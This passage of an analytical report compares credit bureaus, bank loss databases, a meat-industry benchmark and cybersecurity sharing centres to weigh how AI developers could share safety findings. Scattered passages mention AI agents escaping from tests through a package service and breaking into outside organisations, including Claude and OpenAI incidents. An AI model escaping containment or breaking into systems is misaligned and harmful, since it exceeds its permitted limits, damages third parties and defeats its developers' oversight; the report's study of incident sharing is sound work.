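If a new member fails to send its data, a bureau can restrict or suspend that member's access without waiting for a complaint. Jappelli and Pagano found that bureaus elsewhere in Europe threatened sanctions ranging from fines to loss of membership for missing or inaccurate data.

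PayNet relies much less on lenders to check themselves than the British procedure does. Each new member has to install technology that lets the bureau draw records directly from the lender's internal systems. PayNet tests the data at the start, audits it afterwards, and compares it with other lenders' records and with the public filings in which American lenders register their claims on a borrower's equipment. It expels members that misreport, and they may also face lawsuits from borrowers and other members.

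PayNet also requires a new member to share its past contracts as well as its current ones, so a lender cannot keep its old customers secret by sharing only new business. Members buy one file at a time and the system blocks bulk downloads, which prevents a lender from joining, copying the database and leaving.

### Matching access to what a lender supplies

Many British lenders supply some kinds of data and withhold others. Under the *Principles of Reciprocity*, each lender therefore receives the same level of data that it contributes for each product.

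| What the lender supplies | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Defaults only | Defaults; banks can also see accounts at least three months in arrears |
| Full records on one product | Full records, for decisions about that product |
| Full records without overdraft limits | Scores and summaries that reflect other banks' overdraft limits, but not the limits themselves |
| Full records without the extra data on how customers use their cards, although it issues cards | None of the extra card data |
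| Full records and no card data, because it issues no cards | The extra card data as well |

The last two rows distinguish a lender that withholds data from one that has none. A general information club has difficulty telling them apart, but a credit bureau can see whether a lender issues cards. Under the Principles, the bureau likewise accepts an empty return from a new mortgage lender with no defaults if the lender has submitted acceptable test files and can report every month.

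This tolerance has limits. A new bank has few records to trade. According to the *CCDS Post Implementation Review 2024*, British challenger banks wanted more than credit scores for business lending, but reciprocity rules governed the underlying data until the government set up a compulsory scheme.

Other rules reduce what a lender loses to rivals by sharing its data. British lenders may not use shared data to target a particular rival's customers or to pick out new prospects. If one lender supplied 20% or more of the data in a sample, nobody may build a general risk score from it without that lender's agreement. PayNet's reports conceal which lender made each loan. A rival can still win a customer who applies for credit, but it cannot search the database for people to poach.

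*Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1999) gives a reason for lenders to share only defaults rather than full records. In its model, capable borrowers can reduce their risk of default by making more effort, while the others always default. If banks share only defaults, an outside bank takes a default as a sign that the borrower may be incapable and charges more. Capable borrowers work harder to avoid this. If banks also reveal which borrowers are capable, a default no longer damages a capable borrower's reputation, and effort falls to what it would be with no sharing.

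The contrast is probably weaker in practice. A full credit file gives a bank a lot of information about a borrower's past payments but rarely settles whether the borrower is capable, so a default still counts against the borrower. Another argument for sharing only defaults is that the contributor gives away less, because defaulters are the customers a rival is least likely to want.

### Who owns the bureau

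When lenders own a bureau, they decide who may join. Karapetyan and Stacescu modelled that decision. Each new bank brings records that help the existing members, but it also becomes a better-informed competitor for their borrowers. While the bureau is small, the benefit of the records outweighs the added competition. Beyond a certain size, a new member would lower the existing members' profits, so they prefer to keep it out. If there are many banks, an outsider cannot afford to pay the members enough to admit it.

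An independent bureau earns money by selling reports, and each additional lender makes those reports more valuable. In the model, every lender ends up joining a single independent bureau.

Karapetyan and Stacescu's figures are consistent with this. Lender-owned bureaus covered 23.4% of individuals and small businesses in Switzerland and 38.1% in Poland, while independent bureaus in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada covered all small businesses. Their wider comparison of countries also found significantly lower coverage under lender ownership. But independent bureaus were more common in countries with strong institutions, which may also have raised coverage in other ways. To join an independent bureau, lenders have to trust it not to sell one bank privileged access to the whole database. Where courts enforce contracts poorly, lenders may be willing to join only a bureau they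 own.

Independent bureaus can also have incomplete files. When several of them compete for lenders' data, the model predicts no more coverage than under lender ownership. Britain has three large bureaus, and a lender that reports to one need not report to the others. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2026), the country's financial regulator, found that a significant number of credit agreements were missing from at least one of the three. A bureau can therefore have a file on nearly every adult and still miss some of their debts.

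The FCA proposed that a lender that shares data on an agreement with one of these bureaus should have to share it with all three. About 1,150 firms, each with few agreements, share nothing with any bureau, and the proposal would not require them to start. The FCA calculated that such a rule would still cover about 98% of the agreements that a duty on every lender would cover. Under reciprocity, the lenders with most of the agreements had evidently joined at least one bureau, but not all three. The FCA closed its consultation on May 1.

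The regulator had also concluded that the Steering Committee was ineffective at driving change and at representing a range of views, according to the FCA's *Credit reporting*. The committee's rules may be partly to blame, because any one trade association or main bureau could block a change to the Principles. A new governance body is taking over and will review the Principles.

### Who joined PayNet, and what happened next

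PayNet's rule about past contracts let researchers see how lenders behaved before they agreed to share. Liberti and colleagues drew 20,000 borrowers at random and followed more than 400,000 of their contracts from 1998 to 2014. The 218 lenders behind these contracts included eight of the ten largest in the business, and they joined PayNet at different times between 2001 and 2014. The researchers divided the country into markets by type of equipment and region, such as trucks in the Northeast. They used the rate at which borrowers switched lenders as a sign of how strongly private information protected the lenders already in each market.

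Individual lenders' decisions followed the trade-off in Pagano and Jappelli's model: they joined earlier when they had little to protect in their home markets and a lot to learn about new ones. Lenders whose home markets had a switching rate one standard deviation above the average joined about 1.5 years sooner. Those whose potential new markets had a switching rate one standard deviation above the average joined about 1.6 years later, because they could enter such markets without the bureau's help.

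The 23 lenders that joined in the first two years tended to be large and to operate in many markets. They took a risk by handing over their records without knowing what they would receive. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, said at the time, "if everybody waits, what's the good in that?" These early members judged borrowers with statistical models, which improved with more data. Smaller lenders and specialists, which relied more on their own knowledge of customers, joined later.

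That order seems to conflict with Tsoy and Konstantinov's prediction that the firm with more data will refuse to share, but among lenders of similar size, those with a larger share of their own markets joined later. Market dominance made lenders hesitate, and a lender can have a huge number of records without dominating any one market.

After joining, lenders entered 20% more new markets a year, and chose markets where borrowers had switched less often. *Economics of Voluntary Information Sharing* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2018), an earlier version of the study, tested whether the shared data caused this expansion. When a newcomer brought in many records on one kind of equipment in one region, existing members lent more for that equipment in that region. A one-standard-deviation rise in the number of contracts on file increased their lending by 7.4%. Lenders outside the bureau did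 not expand, and neither did members in markets the new records did not cover, a pattern that a general boom in lending would not produce.

Lenders outside the bureau lost business. The 2021 study looked at borrowers who dealt with two lenders, only one of which had joined. Once the member had shared a borrower's file, the borrower's quarterly chance of leaving the non-member rose by 0.7 percentage points, nearly 25% above the usual rate. When the number of members in a non-member's home markets doubled, its market share fell by about an eighth and its delinquency rate rose by half a percentage point, because some of its better customers had left. Non-members then joined sooner, particularly those already losing many borrowers.

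This is the reverse of unravelling, because each lender that joins puts those outside at a greater disadvantage. Borrowers with good payment records also gained, because more lenders would deal with them. Lenders reduced credit to existing customers whose shared records turned out to be bad.

The study's sample limits what it can show about free-riding. It includes only lenders that eventually joined PayNet, because PayNet has no records from those that never did. The results therefore explain more about why some lenders joined before others than about why two of the ten largest stayed out.

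### Altering a record before a rival sees it

A lender that has to share can still try to make its data useless to competitors. If it lowers a reliable customer's credit rating before sharing it, rivals will offer worse terms and the customer will probably stay. Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess documented this kind of manipulation in a 2017 study of lenders legally required to share. Liberti and colleagues describe the motive as protecting the profits that private information brings.

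This is a particularly harmful kind of hidden free-riding, because a false record misleads the other members as well as depriving them of a true one. A give-to-get rule would not have stopped it, since the lender supplied a record on time and in the right format.

Liberti and colleagues argue that PayNet's audits, cross-checks and threat of expulsion help prevent such manipulation. They do not test this directly, but there is good reason to expect less manipulation at PayNet. A rating is the lender's own opinion, so an auditor may struggle to prove that the lender didn't believe it. PayNet instead collects facts, such as the size of a loan and the date of each payment, and calculates its own credit scores from them. To hide a good customer, a lender would have to invent a missed payment, which the borrower could disprove.

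### What loan records have that safety findings lack

Lenders' loan records all have the same few fields, and lenders already keep them for billing. A safety finding, by contrast, might be a sentence about a misconfigured test environment or a hundred-page analysis of an agent's reasoning. An exchange can set a format for the date, the model and the type of failure, but the useful part is usually an explanation. Any rating of a finding's importance can be abused in the same way as a credit rating. A developer can call a serious failure minor, and rivals will pay less attention to it.

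Bureaus can also check whether a lender has left out a loan, because the borrower knows about it and there is often a public filing or a second lender. If a developer's agents escape from a test and nobody outside notices, the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs. California needed a state investigation to arrive at the larger count of OpenAI's incidents that it alleges. To check contributions as PayNet does, an exchange would need direct access to members' test records, which also contain much that competitors would like to know.

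A default mainly reflects badly on the borrower, so a bank can report thousands of defaults without admitting that it did anything wrong. But a developer that reports a safety failure is often reporting its own mistake, and the credit bureaus' protections against poaching would do nothing about the resulting lawsuits.

PayNet had more than 200 members, so it could expel a typical lender and remain almost as useful to the rest. But it needed its largest members, since ten lenders made about 60% of the loans in the sample. An exchange among five or six developers could lose half its findings by expelling one, so a large member has less reason to believe a threat of expulsion.

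A safety exchange may lack the pressure that eventually brought reluctant lenders into PayNet, whose members used shared records to win customers from lenders outside. A developer that stays out of a safety exchange loses customers only if buyers can tell that its rivals have become safer and care enough to switch. Otherwise, it may even gain from its rivals' improved safety.

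## Benchmarking consortia and shared loss databases

Banks also pool records of their operational losses, meaning money lost through failed processes, people or systems, or through outside events such as fraud. For example, one wrong price in a bank's reference data can cause errors in hundreds of trades, or a branch can lose customers' documents during a move and have to pay refunds.

These records resemble safety findings more than loan records do. They embarrass the bank that shares them and could help someone who is suing it. The worst losses are also rare, so a single bank sees few of them. If each bank suffers a certain kind of disaster once every 20 years, 79 banks together see about four a year.

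The Operational Riskdata eXchange Association (ORX) is a not-for-profit association owned by its members. Its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) uses loss data from banks. The ORX database holds 1,292,110 loss events worth €674 billion, or about €520,000 each. After its first five years, ORX had 36 members and 63,554 events, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*.

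### What ORX asks of its members

*Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock 2011, revised 2012) sets out ORX's rules. Members report every operational loss of €20,000 or more, from all their banking activities in all countries. They submit data each quarter, during a two-week window that opens at least six weeks after the quarter ends. They resubmit their whole history each time, which lets them correct old records.

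Each record gives the size of the loss, the country, the line of business and the type of event. Members also report their income, so that readers can compare losses per €100 earned. A bank that cannot yet supply its American losses must also leave out its American income, or it would look safer than it is.

Losses with the same underlying cause count as one event, so a bank that refunds a thousand customers over one flawed product files a single record. A bank also cannot combine separate small losses to reach the threshold. These rules are meant to keep the statistics sound, but they would also stop a member from splitting one finding into three to collect a payment for each.

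ORX grades each submission on punctuality, completeness, format and consistency with the standards, and on how quickly the bank answers questions. If a record looks wrong, ORX passes the test result to the accounting firm PwC, which contacts the bank and relays its answer. An ORX working group then decides whether the data are good enough to release. An independent reviewer must also check each member's data once a year, but the reviewer can be another department of the same bank. A bank could pass most of these tests even if it left a loss out of its records.

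The standards also allow exceptions for legal reasons and give members some choice in how they report money set aside for lawsuits. An opponent who learned the amount would know what the bank expected to pay. The losses that are most damaging to disclose may therefore reach the database late or incomplete.

In return, members can download benchmarks and data on individual events, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*. ORX's *From insight to impact* (2026) lists membership at £47,250 a year plus a joining fee of £59,500. A cheaper tier, ORX Lite, costs £10,250 and includes the annual loss reports but does not require subscribers to submit loss data. ORX sells outsiders the summaries, which reveal little about any one bank, and reserves the individual records for members.

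ORX's growth suggests that banks gain more from the exchange than they lose. Regulation has also helped it grow, because banks use the data to calculate how much capital they must hold. It is harder to tell whether the exchange prevents losses. Member banks' total losses fell to a five-year low in 2025, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled, and ORX's report does not compare members with similar banks outside the exchange.

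### How ORX hides the contributor

A loss in a country where only one member bank operates would identify that bank even with its name removed, so ORX groups countries into regions before it returns the data.

ORX also prevents readers from working out a single bank's losses by subtraction. If the recorded losses for past years rose from 500 to 530 when one bank joined, readers could tell that the new member's past losses were 30. ORX therefore adds historical data only when at least four banks are supplying it, so that readers learn only the combined figure.

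When a member leaves ORX, its past records stay in the database, so the other members cannot work out its losses by comparing totals from before and after it left. The rule also makes unravelling less likely. If the largest firm in the earlier club of five left under this rule, it would take only its future findings with it, and the remaining members would have more reason to stay.

### Why anonymity fails among five members

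Suppose five banks tell an exchange what they lost to system failures last year. Their incomes are public, but their losses are not.

| Bank | Income (€ billion) | Losses (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 80 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 2 |

The exchange publishes only the total loss, €100 million. Bank B subtracts its own €10 million to find that the other four banks lost €90 million, so A cannot have lost more than that. B can then look up the banks' incomes. A earns €75 billion of the other four's €90 billion, so if losses are roughly proportional to income, A lost about €75 million. B's estimate, made without seeing any other bank's loss records, is within about 6% of the true figure of €80 million.

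Bank A learns much less about B. It knows that the other four banks lost 20 in total, so B's losses could be anything up to 20, twice the true figure. Adding up the data partly conceals the small banks' losses but does very little to conceal those of the largest bank, which has the most to disclose.

Line-by-line records would expose A further. Suppose one anonymous entry shows a €45 million loss from a payment system failure in the spring. If newspapers reported in April that A's customers could not make payments, every member would know the entry was A's. Even without the news reports, most readers would suspect A, because the loss is over 1% of E's annual income and less than 0.1% of A's.

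The exchange could combine several kinds of loss or several years, but if A accounts for most of each part, it would still account for most of the total. Readers would also learn less about what went wrong. ORX can release more detail because a reader guessing which bank had a loss has to choose among 79.

### Agri Stats and the uses of a reliable benchmark

Industrial benchmarking services also pool competitors' records, usually to show each firm how its costs and output compare with its rivals'. Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, does this for American meat processors. The US government sued it in September 2023, alleging that it helped them suppress competition. The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes how the service worked.

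When a processor signed up, Agri Stats sent a specialist to connect the two companies' systems, which took two or three weeks. From then on, Agri Stats drew data directly from the processor's general ledger, audited them and converted them to common units. Its give-to-get rule required each processor to provide complete data from every plant. In return, the processor received books of reports, each hundreds of pages long, on costs, wages, output and prices. Supermarkets and restaurants could not buy the reports. Agri Stats estimated that its subscribers produced 98% of America's broiler chicken.

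Agri Stats's system was better than ORX's at preventing free-riding. Processors could not easily leave anything out, and each report listed the contributing companies and plants, so members could check on one another. When the pork producer Seaboard dropped out in 2017, an executive at its rival Smithfield wrote to Agri Stats to ask when Seaboard would return. Agri Stats also tried to persuade Tyson to supply data for all its pork plants by promising to get JBS and Hormel to participate fully too.

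The anonymity was weak. Reports listed plants by line number instead of name, but a plant with an unusual feature was easy to recognise. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that once he had identified a plant in one report, he could trace it through the others, because Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places. Tyson held regular meetings, known as the "naming process", to work out which pork plant was which. The complaint names only eight pork processors, so there were few candidates.

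According to the government, the processors used the reports to raise prices. One sales report ranked a chicken processor's price for a pack of marinated drumsticks seventh among eight sellers and showed how much revenue the processor was losing by charging less than the average. The processor could then charge more with little fear that rivals would undercut it. In its complaint, the government alleges that Tyson raised its average price for one class of packaged chicken by more than 20% between January 2010 and May 2012. Feed costs or demand could also raise chicken prices, and no trial has tested the government's explanation.

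The complaint treats the audits and the give-to-get rule as part of the offence. Cartel members also need to know that the others are not cheating, and Agri Stats' checks assured them of this. The same tools can therefore support a useful exchange or a harmful one, depending largely on what the members share. A weekly price ranking is very useful to a chicken processor working out how much it can charge, but a record of a bank's computer failure last year reveals little about its prices next month.

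### The antitrust safety zone and what replaced it

For about three decades, American firms had a rule of thumb for exchanges like these. In the 1990s the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which share enforcement of federal antitrust law, described a "safety zone" for hospitals and other health care providers that exchanged data on prices and wages. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, none supplied more than 25% of it, and readers could not identify any provider's figures. Lawyers in other industries came to rely on the same conditions.

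The five banks in the example would fail this test because A accounts for 80% of the losses. Almost any club of five with one dominant member would also fail, because if the largest member's share can't exceed 25%, the other four must average at least 18.75% each.

The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023, calling it too permissive on information sharing, and the Commission followed in July. The withdrawal removed the assurance that the agencies would not challenge such exchanges, though it did not make them illegal. Agri Stats would have had trouble meeting the old conditions anyway, since its weekly reports contained the previous week's prices.

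A federal court refused in April 2026 to decide the Agri Stats case without a trial, according to the advocacy group Economic Liberties, which condemned the later settlement. The Justice Department announced the settlement on May 7, eleven days before the trial was due to start. Agri Stats admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement's limits on pooled figures are looser than the old safety zone's.

| | Former safety zone | Proposed Agri Stats judgment |
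|---|---|---|
| Contributors to each figure | At least 5 | At least 3 |
| Largest contributor's share | At most 25% | At most 70% |
| Age of data | More than 3 months | At least 45 days on average; 90 days for production decisions |

The limits on contributors and shares apply to reports that cover at least half of American sales in their segment. They would allow a total of 100 made up of contributions of 70, 29 and 1. If the second firm knew that the third was tiny, it could subtract its own 29 and work out that the largest firm contributed between 70 and 71. Under the old 25% cap, a firm and the rival it was trying to identify could together account for at most half of any total.

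The settlement relies more on other restrictions. Agri Stats must stop issuing its sales reports, rankings and lists of participants, and may no longer show data for individual companies or plants, except for some anonymous figures, mainly on feed. It must also sell nearly all its reports to anyone in the United States, on terms no worse than processors get. The terms bind only Agri Stats, and other exchanges cannot treat them as a new safety zone.

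The give-to-get rule remains in part. Agri Stats can still require processors to contribute data before they buy reports, and can reserve certain performance figures for contributors, but it cannot ask supermarkets for data. A processor that doesn't contribute therefore still gets no reports, but its customers can now read most of what its rivals read. Members also lose the list of contributors, so they will have to trust Agri Stats to enforce the rule.

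A court order entered on May 18 already requires Agri Stats to follow these terms, according to the Justice Department's competitive impact statement. The final judgment also needs the court's approval, which could come only after a 60-day public comment period that began in June. In a separate class action, chicken buyers asked a court in August to approve their own settlement with Agri Stats (Martin, 2026, *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*).

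### What a numerical record leaves out

ORX can check whether a loss record is on time, complete and plausible in amount, but the bank's explanation of the loss is harder to check. ORX's 2012 standards required banks to report causes only for losses of €10 million or more. A bank chose one to three causes from a coded list, under headings such as "People / Staff" and "Internal Systems Failure". Laycock acknowledged that the alleged cause may be a matter of opinion, while the other details about a large loss, such as the bank's role, are facts.

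Broad categories can hide a problem even in a very large database. In 2025, after banks had been pooling loss data for more than 20 years, ORX introduced a more detailed classification, partly to measure "previously elusive" risks such as business continuity and faulty models. It also added flags for issues that cut across categories, because a loss filed as fraud might have begun with a cyberattack or a supplier.

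An exchange of this kind would leave out some of the break-ins by AI agents. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing, so when those incidents happened Anthropic had probably lost less than €20,000 on them, too little to meet ORX's threshold. An exchange can choose to include near misses, as ORIC International does for insurers and asset managers, according to Coombe, in *It's all about data*. But near misses don't appear in the accounts, so it is harder for anyone to check whether a member has reported them all.

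OpenAI's break-in would have qualified for a shared loss database, which would have listed its date, its cost and perhaps the code for an internal systems failure. That record would hardly have helped Anthropic work out which of its own tests to search. An exchange could later add a code for agents that escape from a test, but only once someone had thought of the category.

Explanations are also harder to make anonymous than loss figures. An exchange can hide one bank's loss in a total, but it cannot combine two accounts of how an AI agent escaped in the same way. Removing the details that identify the developer, such as the test and the software involved, may also remove what a rival would need to find the same fault. With only five developers, readers might guess the source even without those details.

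ORX keeps much of this kind of exchange separate from its database. According to its brochure, members use working groups and closed meetings to discuss the problems they have had and how they responded. A rule can require a bank to attend such a meeting or fill in a text box, but the people who hear or read the bank's account have to judge whether it helps.

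## Cybersecurity sharing centres where few members contribute

The centres through which American companies warn each other about cyberattacks usually require no contribution, whereas ORX requires its members to submit every loss above a threshold. These Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) are private non-profits that each collect threat reports from organisations in one sector, analyse them and send out warnings. A presidential directive authorised them in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*. The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, had more than 7,000 members by 2016, according to Fortune's *U.S. Banking Group Forms Unit Aimed at Reducing Cyber Risk* (2016).

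### What the dues buy

FS-ISAC assigns each firm to a tier, mainly by size. In 2015 the tiers ranged from free membership with limited benefits to $49,950 a year. According to FS-ISAC's list of benefits, the tier now determines how many of a firm's staff can read the alerts, from 10 in a low tier to 100 in a high one, with no limit at the top. Automated data feeds are included in the upper tiers and cost extra in the lower ones, and only upper-tier firms can send their security chiefs to a monthly meeting. Health-ISAC charges between $2,400 and $95,000 a year, depending on revenue, but gives every member the same benefits.

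A firm's tier does not depend on what it contributes. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, members at every tier submit information voluntarily. American community banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can sign up just to receive critical alerts. FS-ISAC advises new members to contribute "when ready".

The rules give members some reason to share. FS-ISAC considers a member's sharing activity when it fills seats on the committees that set regional threat levels. It counts public information as a submission only if the member can link it to events at its own firm. To make sharing less risky, it removes the contributor's name from alerts and normally lets recipients pass them only to staff and service providers who need them. But a firm that doesn't want a committee seat can pay its dues, read the alerts and share nothing. The Congressional Research Service concluded that ISACs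 generally cannot prevent free-riding.

### Why a firm might withhold even if sharing costs nothing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each want to protect a set of data. Each firm chooses its security spending *x* to minimise its total expected cost,

*P*(*x*, *y*) × *L* + *x*,

where *L* is the loss from a breach and *P* is the probability of one. The probability falls as the firm spends more, and also as it receives more help, *y*, from its partner. That help equals the partner's spending multiplied by the fraction of its security work that it shares.

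Gordon and colleagues found that firms would choose to share nothing, even in a model that leaves out two obstacles firms face in practice. In the model, sharing has no direct disclosure cost, and a firm gains no customers when its rival suffers a breach.

In the simplest version, a dollar of shared work protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own work. Suppose each firm would spend 10 if it were alone, and can share either half of its work or none. The table shows what the firms spend in each case.

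| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 shares half** | 1 spends 6.7, 2 spends 6.7 | 1 spends 10, 2 spends 5 |
| **Firm 1 shares nothing** | 1 spends 5, 2 spends 10 | 1 spends 10, 2 spends 10 |

If both firms share, each spends 6.7 and receives help worth 3.3, so it has the same protection as before for a third less money. If firm 1 then stops sharing, firm 2 has to raise its own spending to 10. Firm 1 gains from this increase because half of firm 2's work still reaches it, so it can cut its own spending to 5.

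Firm 2 has the same incentive to withhold. Once it withholds too, firm 1 spends 10 whether or not it shares, so even a tiny disclosure cost is enough to stop firm 1 from sharing, and both firms are back where they started.

Sharing always lowers the firms' total expected costs in this model, but it does not always make them safer. If the probability of a breach is 1/((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)), a breach costs 100 and each firm shares three quarters of its work, its spending falls from 9 to 4 and its chance of a breach falls from 10% to 5%. With a different formula, Gordon and colleagues found that a firm would cut its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and its chance of a breach would rise slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%.

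The case for withholding depends on the assumption that outside help makes a firm's own spending less worthwhile. A warning can have the opposite effect, as when OpenAI's July statement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. If firms generally respond this way and share what they discover, the model's conclusion reverses and a firm gains by sharing. Gordon and colleagues mention that shared information could make further spending more worthwhile, but call this unrealistic.

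One proposed remedy is for the centre to charge each firm for its partner's actual losses from breaches and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the partner would expect if both firms shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Suppose firm 2 would lose 100 in a breach, and the chance of one is 5% a year when both firms do this. Firm 1 receives 5 a year and pays 100 in any year when firm 2 has a breach, so on average it breaks even. If firm 1 withholds a warning and the chance rises to 10%, it loses an average of 5 a year. To set the subsidy, the centre would have to know how likely each firm is to suffer a breach and how much sharing reduces the risk, and with that knowledge it would have little need for its members' reports.

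### How competition changes the incentive

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added price competition between the firms, which also choose how much to spend on security technology and how much information to share. According to Gordon and colleagues, in an earlier version of the model these choices affect demand for a firm's products as well as its costs.

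Gal-Or and Ghose found that security spending and information sharing reinforce each other, and that sharing is worth more to larger firms and to firms whose products are close substitutes. In Gordon and colleagues' model, however, shared information tends to replace spending.

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model of data sharing, by contrast, firms became less willing to share as their products became more alike. One likely reason for the difference is that data in their model only lowers a firm's production costs, so a firm that shares loses its cost advantage, whereas better security can also attract customers. The Congressional Research Service argued that firms with similar products and technology can learn more from each other but may be less willing to share because they compete.

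Membership figures give mixed support to the prediction about size. New York State found that 60% of large banking organisations and 25% of small ones belonged to FS-ISAC. But the information technology centre had only 33 members in 2015, and Google, Apple and Facebook were not among them. Membership is only a rough sign of willingness to share, since a member can join and share nothing.

### What members do

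In a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said their company notified an ISAC.

*To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of the 424 members of Switzerland's national centre, who are senior managers responsible for cybersecurity at infrastructure operators and public bodies. Membership and sharing were voluntary. Between October and December 2017, 262 members (62%) replied.

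Members rated the usefulness of sharing at an average of 4.1 out of 5 but did not do much of it. When asked whether they frequently shared their own knowledge, they averaged 2.7, slightly below the neutral answer of 3. On average, they said they commented on information that others had shared somewhere between "rarely" (less than 10% of the times they could have) and "occasionally" (about 30%).

The researchers then compared members' answers, using the 188 complete enough for the analysis:

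- **Effort:** members who found sharing laborious or time-consuming shared and commented less. Each extra point on the five-point effort scale went with a drop of about 0.23 points in how often they shared.
- **Reciprocity:** members who expected others to help them in return shared and commented more.
- **Trust:** members who trusted their colleagues' security knowledge shared more often, but did not comment significantly more.
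- **Reputation:** the hope of gaining status in the group made no significant difference.

These results are self-reports from one point in time. An overworked manager may both share little and find sharing laborious, without one causing the other. The survey also cannot distinguish members who withheld information from those who had little to report.

Mermoud and colleagues warned against making sharing compulsory in response. They argued that the right penalties would be hard to set, and that members might technically comply by sharing irrelevant, late or false information. They thought gentle encouragement would probably work better, but called this speculation. Their survey could not test it because no Swiss member had a legal duty to share. Their finding about effort suggests that making reports quicker to write would be a less controversial step.

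Free-riding may do the most harm early in a programme. In *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs*, Naugle, Silva and Aamir (2017) simulated a programme at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, modelling the decisions of managers and cyber defenders in each organisation. In the simulation, free-riding made sharing more volatile and less useful early on, but cost savings and members' belief in the value of the information made success likely later. A programme has to survive long enough to reach that stage. The food industry's ISAC, for example, closed because its members shared too little.

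The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme shows how sharing can collapse when it depends on a few contributors. The programme began in 2016 and distributes machine-readable indicators of attack, such as a known hacker's internet address, free to participants. The government could not use a give-to-get rule, because the law behind the programme barred it from demanding information in return. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the volume of shared indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The number of participants also fell, but the auditors attributed much of the drop in volume to one federal agency that had stopped contributing.

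### Replacing dues with insurance

Liu, Zafar and Au (2014), in *Rethinking FS-ISAC*, attribute low contributions to the way centres set their fees. They modelled free membership, fees based on a firm's assets and fees based on how much information it requests. All three can lead to free-riding or no sharing at all, because a firm's fee does not depend on what it contributes.

One proposal is for the centre to replace its dues with an insurance premium. Every member would pay the average expected loss from breaches across the membership, and the centre would use the money to compensate members that suffer a breach. A member that shares a useful warning lowers everyone's expected losses, and so lowers its own premium. Large firms would also pay a supplement to small ones, since an equal premium would otherwise be a bad deal for firms with small expected losses.

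Liu and colleagues conclude that this would produce the best level of sharing for the group as a whole, which seems too optimistic. In the earlier club of five firms, each finding was worth 1 to each of the other four, so sharing one would cut the group's expected losses by 4 and each firm's premium by 0.8. A firm would therefore share if the disclosure cost were 0.5, but not if it were 1.2, even though the group would still gain. In a club of 100 firms, a member would get back only a hundredth of what its warning saved the group.

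Insurance also weakens a firm's reason to protect itself. If a firm in a 100-firm pool prevents $100 of its own losses, it saves only $1 in premiums, so it will not spend more than $1 to prevent them.

Liu and colleagues also simulated 100 firms over 120 months, and total losses fell over time under the insurance plan. But they assumed that insured firms would share information and uninsured firms would not. The simulation therefore shows the value of sharing but does not test whether insurance would persuade firms to share.

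### Why strong firms may put up with silent members

A member that only receives warnings can still make the others safer. In January 2009 Heartland Payment Systems, then the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. The breach affected dozens of its partners, including small banks in Kentucky and Arkansas. A bank that helped a company like Heartland keep hackers out would have been protecting its own customers, even if it got no information in return.

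This is a safety spillover, and it gives large banks a reason to warn small ones for free. Valerie Abend, FS-ISAC's chief executive in spring 2026, consulted more than 250 people about the centre's future. According to FS-ISAC, members and authorities raised supplier risk more often than any other concern. Banks may also lose little by sharing, because the address of a hacker's server reveals hardly anything about a bank's own business. In American Banker's *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing*, one bank's representative said that "we don't compete on safety and soundness".

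A large centre can work well when only a few members contribute, because the same attack often hits many members. Suppose criminals send the same fraudulent email to 350 banks, and each bank has only a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one bank reports it is about 97%. Most reports after the first good one would add little. The share of members that contribute is therefore a poor measure of whether a centre works. The number of attacks its warnings stopped would be a better measure, but it is much harder to count.

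FS-ISAC still wants its members to share more, and Abend's first request to them was to share threat intelligence in real time. American Banker reported that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and six other large banks had formed a smaller group to exchange internal security details, one of a couple of dozen such groups within FS-ISAC. Members of a small group can more easily notice who never contributes, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that informal networks can discourage free-riding by excluding those who don't.

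But a small group cannot count on one member to report what another leaves out. If five AI developers each had a 1% chance of reporting the same attack, the group would have only about a 5% chance of hearing about it.

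## Empty, duplicate and late contributions, and how the Cyber Threat Alliance scores them

Under a quota, each of those five developers would have to report something, but it could choose whatever would harm it least to share. AMTSO, a standards body for antivirus testing, sets a quota for its malware exchange, the Real-Time Threat List. According to AMTSO's *RTTL whitepaper* (2025), members who want full access should submit at least 200 new malicious files a day. A member could send 200 variants of one common virus and withhold the file that reveals a new group of attackers.

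### Four forms of hidden free-riding

Security companies mostly exchange indicators of attack, such as hackers' internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. The table shows how a firm could meet a quota with material of little use. The AI examples are invented, but some borrow details from the Hugging Face break-in.

| Form | In threat data | In an AI incident report |
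|---|---|---|
| Trivial | A malicious file that hit one computer and will never reappear | A chatbot wrote something rude and the usual filter caught it |
| Sanitised | A server's address, without the date or the type of malware | "Agents exceeded the limits of a test", with no mention of the package service they used to get out |
| Duplicated | An address copied from a public blacklist | One break-in written up as three reports, one for each victim |
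| Late | The address of a server that the hackers abandoned a month ago | An account of an escape that arrives after a rival's agents have escaped the same way |

All of these can also happen innocently. A second report of the same failure may even be valuable, because it shows that the fault isn't confined to one company's models.

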